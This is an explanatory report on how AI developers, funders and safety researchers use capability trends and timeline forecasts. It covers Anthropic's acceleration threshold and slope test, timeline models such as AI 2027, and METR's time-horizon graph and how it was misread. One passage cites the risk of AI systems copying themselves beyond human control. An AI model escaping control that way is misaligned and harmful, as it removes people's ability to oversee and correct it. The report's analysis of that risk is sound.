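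Anthropic explained the current threshold in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Under version 3.1, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only a speed-up caused by AI counts, not one caused by hiring more people or buying more chips, because Anthropic wants early warning of a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

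By then Anthropic had run out of tests that could show a model was safely below the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February 2026 Risk Report had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Anthropic's models had already saturated most of the autonomy evaluations. Mythos Preview then beat the best human results on the company's automated research tasks. In another survey, one of 18 employees thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it.

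### Anthropic's slope test

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began checking whether its models had started to improve faster, using an adapted version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. The reasoning is that AI cannot have accelerated progress if there was no acceleration, but if there was, Anthropic has to find out why.

The company calls its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Relatively few models and benchmarks appear in both the public and internal data, so the link between the two is weak and AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

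For the slope test, Anthropic used only its own models, took each one's best configuration, and dropped any model that hadn't set a new high. It then fitted two connected straight lines to the remaining scores over time, with a break at a chosen model:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast. Anthropic repeated the calculation with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

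The spread is unsurprising because so few models come after the break. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model arrived two months after the last one with a score 5 points higher. That is 30 points a year, a ratio of 2 to the earlier rate. If the new model's score could be off by 2 points in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8.

The score for Mythos Preview was uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy to show how far the model exceeded them. To estimate the error, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the resulting error bars were large. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held up, and recalculated the index as of each earlier release to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. Anthropic was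 most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It concluded that its capability trend had bent upwards but that it couldn't tell whether the change would last.

Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said that AI had not helped them significantly. It also pointed out that any help would have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed much to its own development. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of widely varying answers). Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and that doubling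 progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Anthropic also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions. In most of the cases it examined, the contribution turned out to be smaller than claimed or different from what was claimed.

These arguments are reasonable, but outsiders can check very little of them. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research details were sensitive. It said it gave external reviewers more detail. Anthropic gave a different main reason for its overall decision, which was that its staff had used the model extensively and the model didn't seem close to replacing them. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

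This is the best-documented case of a developer using an outside producer's work. Anthropic used Epoch's method and data in a calculation for a formal safety assessment, and the result led it to investigate further. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, which it had tested separately, and not because of this result.

### Later models and the 2× question

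The steeper trend seems to extend beyond one model. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the AECI in July 2026, slightly above Claude Fable 5, and was the first Opus model to fall on the steeper trend. He objected that the autonomy tests were saturated and that Anthropic was relying on impressions instead. Anthropic again judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not crossed the threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

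In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". This statement would still be true if progress had more than doubled for other reasons, or if AI had doubled it only briefly. METR later found that progress on well-defined tasks had nearly doubled, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement because the threshold depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size.

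Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release to find out whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings can support Anthropic's judgement, but they are not an independent assessment of whether the model met the 2× test.

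### The Rosetta Stone method at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind funded the "Rosetta Stone" study behind the ECI. Rohin Shah, a research scientist there, told Epoch AI that the company uses the study's method to understand what its unreleased models can do, and that this supports "a wide variety of decision-making". His colleagues were also trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities. He called that work promising but wasn't sure they would use it.

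Shah was well placed to know, and his doubt about the forecasting work makes the rest of his statement more credible. But he is a user whom Epoch chose to quote, like Philip Fox in Germany, and he didn't say which decisions the method supported. They could have been about safety or about which version of a model to develop further.

OpenAI also has an internal version of the ECI, so three of the leading developers measure capability in much the same way. Of the three, only Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it used such a measure in a particular safety decision.

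### Forecasts that developers pay for

Google DeepMind also commissioned *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch extended current trends in compute, electricity and data to 2030. Epoch estimated what inputs developers would need to maintain the current rate of progress, and concluded that they could probably overcome each of the obstacles it examined. It then projected how AI would perform in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

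A company could use a report like this to decide whether to plan for larger data centres, or to explain existing plans to investors, officials or the public. The commission doesn't show which use Google DeepMind had in mind, or whether anyone there changed a plan after reading the report. Epoch says that before it takes on a partner, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over publishable work. This reduces the risk that a client dictates the conclusions, though a client still influences which questions Epoch studies.

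Most of the developer-funded projects that Epoch AI discloses involve benchmarks or model evaluations rather than forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for work on benchmarks (including FrontierMath, in OpenAI's case), while xAI and Google DeepMind paid for evaluations of their models. This suggests that developers have hired Epoch more often to assess their current models than to forecast trends, although the list can leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

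### The same trends in opposite arguments

Developers also use trends to persuade. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that the length of task AI can complete, called its time horizon, was doubling roughly every four months, and that AI systems could manage tasks that take a person weeks in 2027 if the trend continued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) summarises his position as wanting AI to advance at a rate that lets safety practices stay ahead of capabilities. Amodei also presented this as a way to remain competitive with China and deliver benefits in medicine and biology, so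 he was not arguing for a halt.

Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described it as both "the new leading model" and the company's first release since the call for pacing. The release could be seen as contradicting that call, or as consistent with it, since Amodei wanted safety work to keep up and METR and another outside group had tested the model before its release. The announcement alone can't settle which interpretation is right, because it doesn't show what Anthropic would have released, and when, without the essay.

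OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for having an automated AI researcher. This is a target rather than a forecast because OpenAI can try to reach it sooner by spending more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI.

People who accept the same trend can disagree about what to do. With a doubling every four months, time horizons grow eightfold in a year. A company buying chips has reason to order early, because a competitor that keeps to the trend will soon have a far more useful product. Someone who wants slower development can argue that safety evaluations go out of date quickly. If an evaluation takes six months, new models will have nearly three times the tested model's time horizon when the evaluation ends. The trend makes both arguments more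 urgent, and the choice between them depends on how likely the reader thinks a catastrophe is, how much the benefits are worth, and whether rivals would slow down too.

A developer that cites a trend in public may have reached its view for other reasons. Anthropic could have wanted outside evaluators even if doubling times had been twice as long, and OpenAI could have based its 2028 target on its own research plans.

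### What the companies keep private

Developers publish very little about the decisions that forecasts are most likely to affect, such as how many chips to order, how large to make the next model and whether to cancel a training run. System cards contain little about these decisions because companies usually publish them after deciding to release a model. A chip order also depends on expected sales, available electricity and rivals' plans, as well as on scaling laws.

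The published cases are also a selective sample of how developers use forecasts. A developer writes a system card explaining why it cleared a model for release, but it may announce nothing if an internal forecast persuades it not to train a model. If a company's documents don't mention a forecaster's work, the company might not use that work, or it might use it every week and see no reason to tell its competitors.

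Developers probably depend least on outside producers for information about their own models, since they can measure these directly and know about unreleased ones months before anyone else. They know much less about their competitors' models. Anthropic had hundreds of internal benchmarks for its index, but it still relied on Epoch's public data for most of the models, including scores for other companies' systems.

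## Evidence from safety researchers' and funders' plans

Safety researchers and the foundations that fund them rarely see an AI model before its release, so they depend more than developers do on published data. They also have practical reasons to want to know when very capable AI will arrive. For example, the date can affect whether a foundation should fund a five-year training programme or a project that will finish next summer. Some of these researchers and funders have built forecasting models that use compute and capability trends to produce a timeline, a forecast of when a named level of AI will arrive. These models use published figures as parameters, but plans that changed because of those figures are much harder to find.

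### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated when developers would have enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her "biological anchors" were estimates of the training compute needed, based on the human brain. She also projected how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) developers would have. Her median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

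The core of such a model is a division. If transformative AI needs R times the effective compute of today's largest run, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

t = log R / log g

If R is a million, the wait is 6 years when g is 10 and 12.6 years when g is 3. Published trends help to estimate g but are much less useful for R, which in Cotra's model depended on how much computation the brain does. Estimates of that span orders of magnitude, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that the forecast date is highly sensitive to such inputs. It also cites a critic's point that people who start with different beliefs about the brain may be largely unmoved by the model's calculations.

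In 2023 Epoch AI released a similar model, the *Direct approach interactive model*, which estimates R from scaling laws instead of the brain. Even its estimate of g relies partly on judgement. The model starts from a measured rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision, about 2.5× a year, and multiplies it by a factor from an internal poll, because progress towards transformative AI might be faster or slower.

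Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much the inputs to Epoch's model mattered by replacing its figures for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The 169 participants were either experts, mostly in AI or catastrophic risk, or superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

| Source of inputs | Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | Median arrival | Model's probability by 2070 | Forecasters' own probability by 2070 |
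|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 34–91% | 2036 | 76% | – |
| Experts | 6–20% | 2052 | 65% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 6–11% | 2065 | 53% | 3.75% |

Spending growth made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The tournament's spending forecasts now look much too low, because training compute has grown fivefold a year and chips have not become cheaper nearly fast enough to explain that without a steep rise in spending. A funder who relied on the superforecasters' inputs would have planned for a date 29 years later than one who used Epoch's.

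The last two columns show that people can accept a model's inputs without accepting its output. Epoch's model, run with the superforecasters' own figures, gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they put the chance below 4% when asked directly. A planner can likewise take a number from Epoch's database, run it through a timeline model and then disregard the result.

### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

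The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario told month by month. Co-author Eli Lifland says in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that its overall timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. The authors wanted the story to be as plausible as that much detail allowed, and Lifland thinks specific hypotheses are worth working through even if each is unlikely.

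The Project also published quantitative forecasts alongside the story. One of its models extrapolated METR's time horizons to predict when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to replace an AI company's best programmers while working much faster and in many copies. With every parameter at its median, the model gave January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

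In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the same milestone for December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's January 2027. About two of those years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it reaches the superhuman level. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, and its code contained a bug that exaggerated the speed-up. Counting the compute that researchers need for experiments added about another year, and slower projected growth in a leading company's compute and workforce added one more. The remaining year came from new parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons.

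New measurements therefore explain only a small part of the revision. The Project says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did, so it is hard to credit or blame the data's producers for the forecast dates, even though both models relied on METR's work and the forecasts published with *AI 2027* cited Epoch's work.

The new model extrapolates time horizons to estimate when an "automated coder" could replace a company's entire programming staff. It then estimates how quickly AI would learn to choose good research directions, and how much faster research would go once AI did all of it. The Project's members don't fully trust the results either. With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

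METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used a simpler version of a more complex timelines model to test whether the conclusions depended on the complexity, and found that they were fairly robust to simplification. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the two models share too many assumptions for one to confirm the other.

### From the ECI to a date

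Lifland told Epoch that his team had used the published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to determine the recent rate of software progress, meaning how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. That rate became a parameter in their "upcoming timelines+takeoff model", presumably the AI Futures Model.

The ECI doesn't measure this directly. Scores rise because developers use more compute as well as because they use it better, so a forecaster has to separate the two. Ho and colleagues made such an estimate in the study behind the index, and Ho and colleagues describe their rate as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. In a simple version of the calculation, let k be the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds to a model's score. The best score rises by 14 points a year and training compute grows fivefold, which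 is 0.7 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. Software progress, on the same scale, is then

s = 14 / k − 0.7

If k is 10, s is 0.7, which means software progress of 5× a year, but if k is 12, progress is only 2.9× a year. A modest disagreement about k therefore changes the estimate of software progress a lot. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the first model in the series, OpenAI's o1-mini, a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0.

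Kokotajlo thinks developers caused much of the recent speed-up by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. If he is right, the 14-point rate, which is measured from September 2024, overstates what software will contribute later.

In a model based on time horizons, a higher estimate of software progress does not necessarily bring the forecast date closer, because much of the effect cancels out. Suppose the horizon trend, continued at its present pace, reaches the target in five years. A higher estimate of software progress means that effective compute will grow faster, but also that it grew faster in the past. Each doubling of the time horizon must therefore have taken more effective compute, so the target is further away by the same proportion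 and the forecast is still five years.

The software rate matters once something else changes, such as the supply of chips. The table shows how the five-year forecast changes if compute growth drops immediately from 5× to about 2.2× a year, which is half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale.

| Software progress | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves | Both compute growth and software progress halve |
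|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 5.0 years | 7.7 years | 10 years |
| 3.5× a year | 5.0 years | 7.0 years | 10 years |
| 10× a year | 5.0 years | 6.3 years | 10 years |

In the third column, raising software progress from 2× to 10× a year makes the date 1.4 years earlier. The last column is based on a 2025 paper. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that a compute shortage would also slow software progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and that time horizons would grow half as fast. In the paper's slowdown scenario, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates assume the old seven-month doubling time and now look too late, but the four-year gap shows how much the compute forecast could matter. The argument assumes that AI doesn't start improving its own software so quickly that compute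 hardly matters.

There is also an indirect route through diminishing returns. Timeline models of this kind often use the equation

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

S is software efficiency, R is now research effort, and β describes how much harder each further improvement becomes. If R grows steadily, S eventually grows at R's growth rate divided by β. A forecaster who measures faster software progress for the same growth in research should therefore infer a lower β, which makes research by AI more productive in the forecast. METR found that its forecast date depended most on β and the speed of automation, and only modestly on the other parameters. The ECI may therefore matter more for what it implies about β than as a growth rate.

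How time horizons grow is a larger source of disagreement. Kokotajlo prefers a curve that rises faster than exponentially. When he changed it to an exponential and kept his other parameters the same, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. An exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030. Measurements of past models can't show which curve is right, because the curves look similar over a short period.

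### What users told Epoch

The impact report in which Lifland described using the ECI quotes ten users of Epoch's work. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, said that its AI grantmaking strategy depended heavily on timelines. He said Epoch's reports were "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" as his team updated its timelines analysis. His testimonial comes closest to describing a funding decision, but he didn't name a grant that the foundation made, refused or resized because of Epoch's numbers.

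Other answers describe lighter uses, such as citation. Markus Anderljung, director of policy and research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), said Epoch was among the organisations he cited most often. Adam Kaufman, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-5 Pro turn Epoch's statistics into a large set of flashcards so that he would have the right numbers ready for rough calculations. He uses the figures as parameters in calculations that he may never write down, so counting references would miss this kind of influence.

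Epoch AI collected the testimonials in its 2025 impact survey. It asked "key stakeholders who benefit from our work" how its research had supported them in the past year, then published some of the replies in a report in which it also asked readers for $3 million. This method favours positive replies, because people who had found the research useless were unlikely to be on the list, the question assumed that the research had helped, and Epoch picked the answers. Epoch didn't say how many people it had asked or how many had replied, so the ten quotations could represent most of the respondents or a small minority.

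Some of the users also have ties to Epoch. Coefficient Giving has funded it, and Epoch's board includes Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built another well-known timeline model. These ties don't make the statements false, and Lifland's and Muehlhauser's are specific enough to be credible. But when a few people produce the data, build the models and fund the work, one mistake can affect all of it. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks can produce correlated errors in forecasts.

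Testimonials can show that people use Epoch's work in a particular way. To measure its influence, a survey would have to include people who had no reason to praise Epoch and ask what they would have done without its work, though a grantmaker might not know the answer.

### When a forecast should change a plan

A forecast is useful to a planner if it could lead to a better choice. Suppose a foundation can afford to fund either safety tests for current models or training for new researchers, who will need several years to become productive. How much good each project does depends on whether AI that can automate programming arrives by 2030.

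| Project | Arrives by 2030 | Arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 60 | 40 |
| Training researchers | 20 | 100 |

If p is the probability of arrival by 2030, the expected payoffs are

tests: 60p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 20p

training: 20p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 80p

The tests and training have equal expected value when p is 60%. A foundation that puts p at 40% expects 48 from the tests and 68 from training, so it should fund training. If a new forecast raises its estimate to 55%, training is still better, by 56 to 51. At 70%, the tests are better, by 54 to 44.

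The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of a forecast before anyone has seen it. Suppose the foundation could commission a study that has a 40% chance of raising p to 70% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 20%. It would then fund the tests in the first case and training in the second, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 54 + 0.6 × 84 = 72, which is 4 more than it expects without the study. Knowing the answer for certain would add 16. A study that could only move p to 55% or 30% would be worth nothing here, however accurate it was, because the foundation would fund training either way.

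Lifland's whole forecast would have to move about two and a half years earlier to reverse the foundation's choice. He puts the chance of an automated coder at 10% by mid-2027 and 50% by mid-2032, an average rise of 8 percentage points a year, and reversing the choice takes a rise of more than 20 points. The 1.4-year difference between slow and fast software progress wouldn't be enough, but a revision as large as the one between the AI Futures Project's two models would be enough if it moved the forecast earlier.

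A large funder, by contrast, ranks hundreds of possible grants, and some will always be close to the cut-off. A small change in p can reverse the order of two of those without affecting the rest. This may be why a foundation like Coefficient Giving would update its timelines analysis, while a researcher with one promising project could reasonably ignore it. The gain from reordering them is still small if the two grants were almost equally good.

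### Policies that depend on dates

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They argue that some policies are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. These include hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking capabilities and setting up forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on the date. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to the labour market makes sense only if it isn't.

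In the foundation's table, a robust policy would be a row with the highest number in both columns. A project worth 70 if AI arrived early and 110 if it arrived late would beat the tests and the training at every value of p, so the foundation could choose it without agreeing on a date. Few real policies are robust in this sense. Building an evaluation team early is useful on either date, but whether it is a better use of the money than the alternative may depend on the date.

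People can disagree as much about the payoffs as about the probabilities. Those who want to prepare for early arrival often argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but point out that, taken to extremes, it can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Premature regulation can also burden small companies and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result.

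They propose tying different policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Support for research should continue regardless. Labour policy can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the unemployment and retraining systems beforehand. Because that takes years, they still need some forecast of when the disruption will come.

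The report also recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multi-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research, but it advises against making any response automatic. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. This caution is sensible, but it also suggests that a government could reassess at every trigger without acting.

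Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a highly robust signal and specific arrival dates as a weak one. They call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "of limited operational consequence". That may be true for a government building expertise over decades, but the difference could decide whether someone who would graduate in 2030 starts a doctorate. Sarma and colleagues still favour spending more on forecasting because better indicators help planners notice when to reconsider. They have a stake in their funding advice, since they say funders should expand evaluation work at organisations including RAND.

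### Elmore's objection and the replies

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most timeline updates are irrelevant to decisions. In her view, people have known for years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, and should now be working on solutions. She campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier model development, which she would want whether the danger was three years away or ten. She suspects that a project is too fragile to be worth doing if every small change in a forecast affects it.

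She accepts that a good timeline estimate can inform people's work or help them persuade others, but she objects to how some people respond when estimates change. They abandon a promising project because it would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat the median date as a deadline, although a project can do good before it is finished and there is a 50% chance that AI will arrive after the median.

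Her critics agree that people plan too much around medians, but many of them don't think the right plan is already known. Someone choosing whom to recruit needs to know roughly how long the recruits will have before AI arrives. If it may arrive within five years, it makes sense to approach senior researchers who can contribute immediately. If it is fifteen years away, teaching undergraduates could achieve much more. A funder who has found only adequate founders for a new organisation also needs a rough timeline, because waiting two years for better ones does little harm if AI is far off and a great deal if it is near. Critics also say that timeline models have drawn the attention of governments that would otherwise have focused on other problems.

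Elmore's position is consistent if a pause is the best option at every plausible date. In that case, the dispute is mostly about the payoffs, and a better forecast can't resolve it. Her advice is weaker for people whose work takes years to produce results, although even they can ignore most forecast updates. A recruiter who has chosen undergraduates over senior researchers has no reason to reconsider if a forecast moves by three months, but might if it moves by five years.

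## A case report: how METR's time-horizon graph was used and misread

Both of the AI Futures Project's timeline models rely on a graph that METR first published in March 2025. It plots the length of tasks that AI agents can complete against each model's release date. Within a year it had reached people far outside AI safety. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom was speeding up or slowing down. The graph spread without many of METR's qualifications.

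### What METR set out to measure

METR presented the graph as a tool for managing risk. Kwa and colleagues begin their paper by warning that AI systems could develop weapons on their own or copy themselves beyond human control. They point out that many developers had promised to base their safeguards on measured capabilities, which requires good measurements. METR's launch post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), lists benchmarks, forecasts and risk management as the areas where the work matters.

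The researchers extrapolated to month-long tasks because an AI system that could complete them might produce a great deal of economic value and might also be capable of catastrophic harm. The projected date could therefore interest both investors and safety researchers.

The 170 tasks came from three collections. The first has 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The second, HCAST, has 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One of them, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. The third has seven research problems in machine learning that take eight hours each.

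METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as a task's length. It left out failed attempts, which were almost half of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks, and used its own researchers' estimates for 21 tasks without human times. On tasks with graded scores, an AI agent passed if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

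METR fitted a logistic curve to each model's passes and failures to get its 50% time horizon. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach each milestone about two years (3.3 doublings) later than forecast.

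### Running out of hard tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite to 157 HCAST tasks, five research problems and the same 66 very short tasks as before, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The long-run doubling time barely changed, but the doubling time since 2024 was less than half the long-run one. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The mistake had inflated recent models' horizons.

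Neither revision solved the shortage of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and others that it usually fails. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the recent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

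The warning about horizons above 16 hours came in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph. The graph could show little about the strongest models of mid-2026 except that they had reached the top of its scale.

In one of the judgement tasks that METR added in November 2026, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper says that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure".

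### Two figures for Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025 METR announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. A reader who saw only the 50% figure might think the model could take over most of an afternoon's work, but the 80% figure suggests that it needs checking after every small job.

Both figures come from the same curve. The odds of success fall by a factor of four, from 4 to 1 (80%) to even (50%), as tasks become 10.7 times longer. The curve therefore predicts a success rate of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

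This is an unusually slow decline. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) used METR's data to explore a simpler model, in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate would then be 0.5^(t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would be about a third of h, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5.

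The 27-minute figure may partly reflect the shape of the fitted curve. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa explained that a two-parameter logistic curve cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short tasks. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noted that the model had passed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. A curve that falls steadily with task length cannot fit that pattern well.

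Both figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. How long someone can safely leave the model running depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone checks the result.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in the first group could delegate those and keep the others.

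The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. METR found that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of the tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. A system with an hour-long horizon in programming could therefore still fail at office tasks that take a person two minutes.

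### What got lost in retelling

The abstract of METR's paper predicts that, if the results generalise to real work, AI will automate many month-long software tasks within five years. The summary of METR's post launching the graph omits that condition and says that agents will complete a large fraction of tasks lasting days or weeks "in under five years". The caption of the paper's main figure allows for a tenfold measurement error and says "under a decade", which METR's website also used later.

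News reports simplified the result further. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. But doubling a time horizon does not double performance. On a curve with a slope of 1, doubling a model's horizon from two to four hours raises its success rate on one-hour tasks from 67% to 80%.

Other readers extended the trend to different kinds of work. Todd, in *The most important graph in AI*, wrote that projecting the trend forward "appears to get us to 'AGI' by 2028". That conclusion also assumes that progress on self-contained software tasks will carry over to most of what people do, which METR's paper treats as an open question.

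In his January note, Kwa wrote that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he said he had no idea whether its true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also warned that doubling a horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate. A more capable agent may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so people spend longer helping it each time.

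*This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, by Grace Huckins in MIT Technology Review, covered these misunderstandings the following month. METR recommended the article as "particularly nuanced". Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told Huckins that people were reading too much into the graph, a comment Thompson recounts in his own list of myths about it. METR's researchers also doubted that others would include their caveats when describing the work.

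Their doubts were justified. The New York Times article in The Star mentions Huckins's piece and explains that the chart doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover. But it also describes the trend in terms of the length of task that an agent could complete "reliably", although the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length.

### Witkin's critique and METR's answers

Some critics thought the graph was unsound even with its caveats. Witkin's Transformer article, *Against the METR graph*, argues that no meaningful conclusions can be drawn from it. He first criticizes the tasks, which are automatically scored, rarely penalize a single mistake and never involve working with other people or agents. METR had given each longer task a "messiness" score for how closely it resembled difficult real work. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this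 should have been the headline result.

Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited its testers largely through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that it had times from about three successful attempts per task. METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, although there were bonuses for success and for the fastest time. The testers also lacked context, and on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes they spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. When METR compared contractors with its own engineers on problems in METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

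Witkin also found that about a third of the HCAST task families he could identify had public solutions, which models might have memorised. Finally, METR treated each task's human completion time as exact when calculating its confidence intervals.

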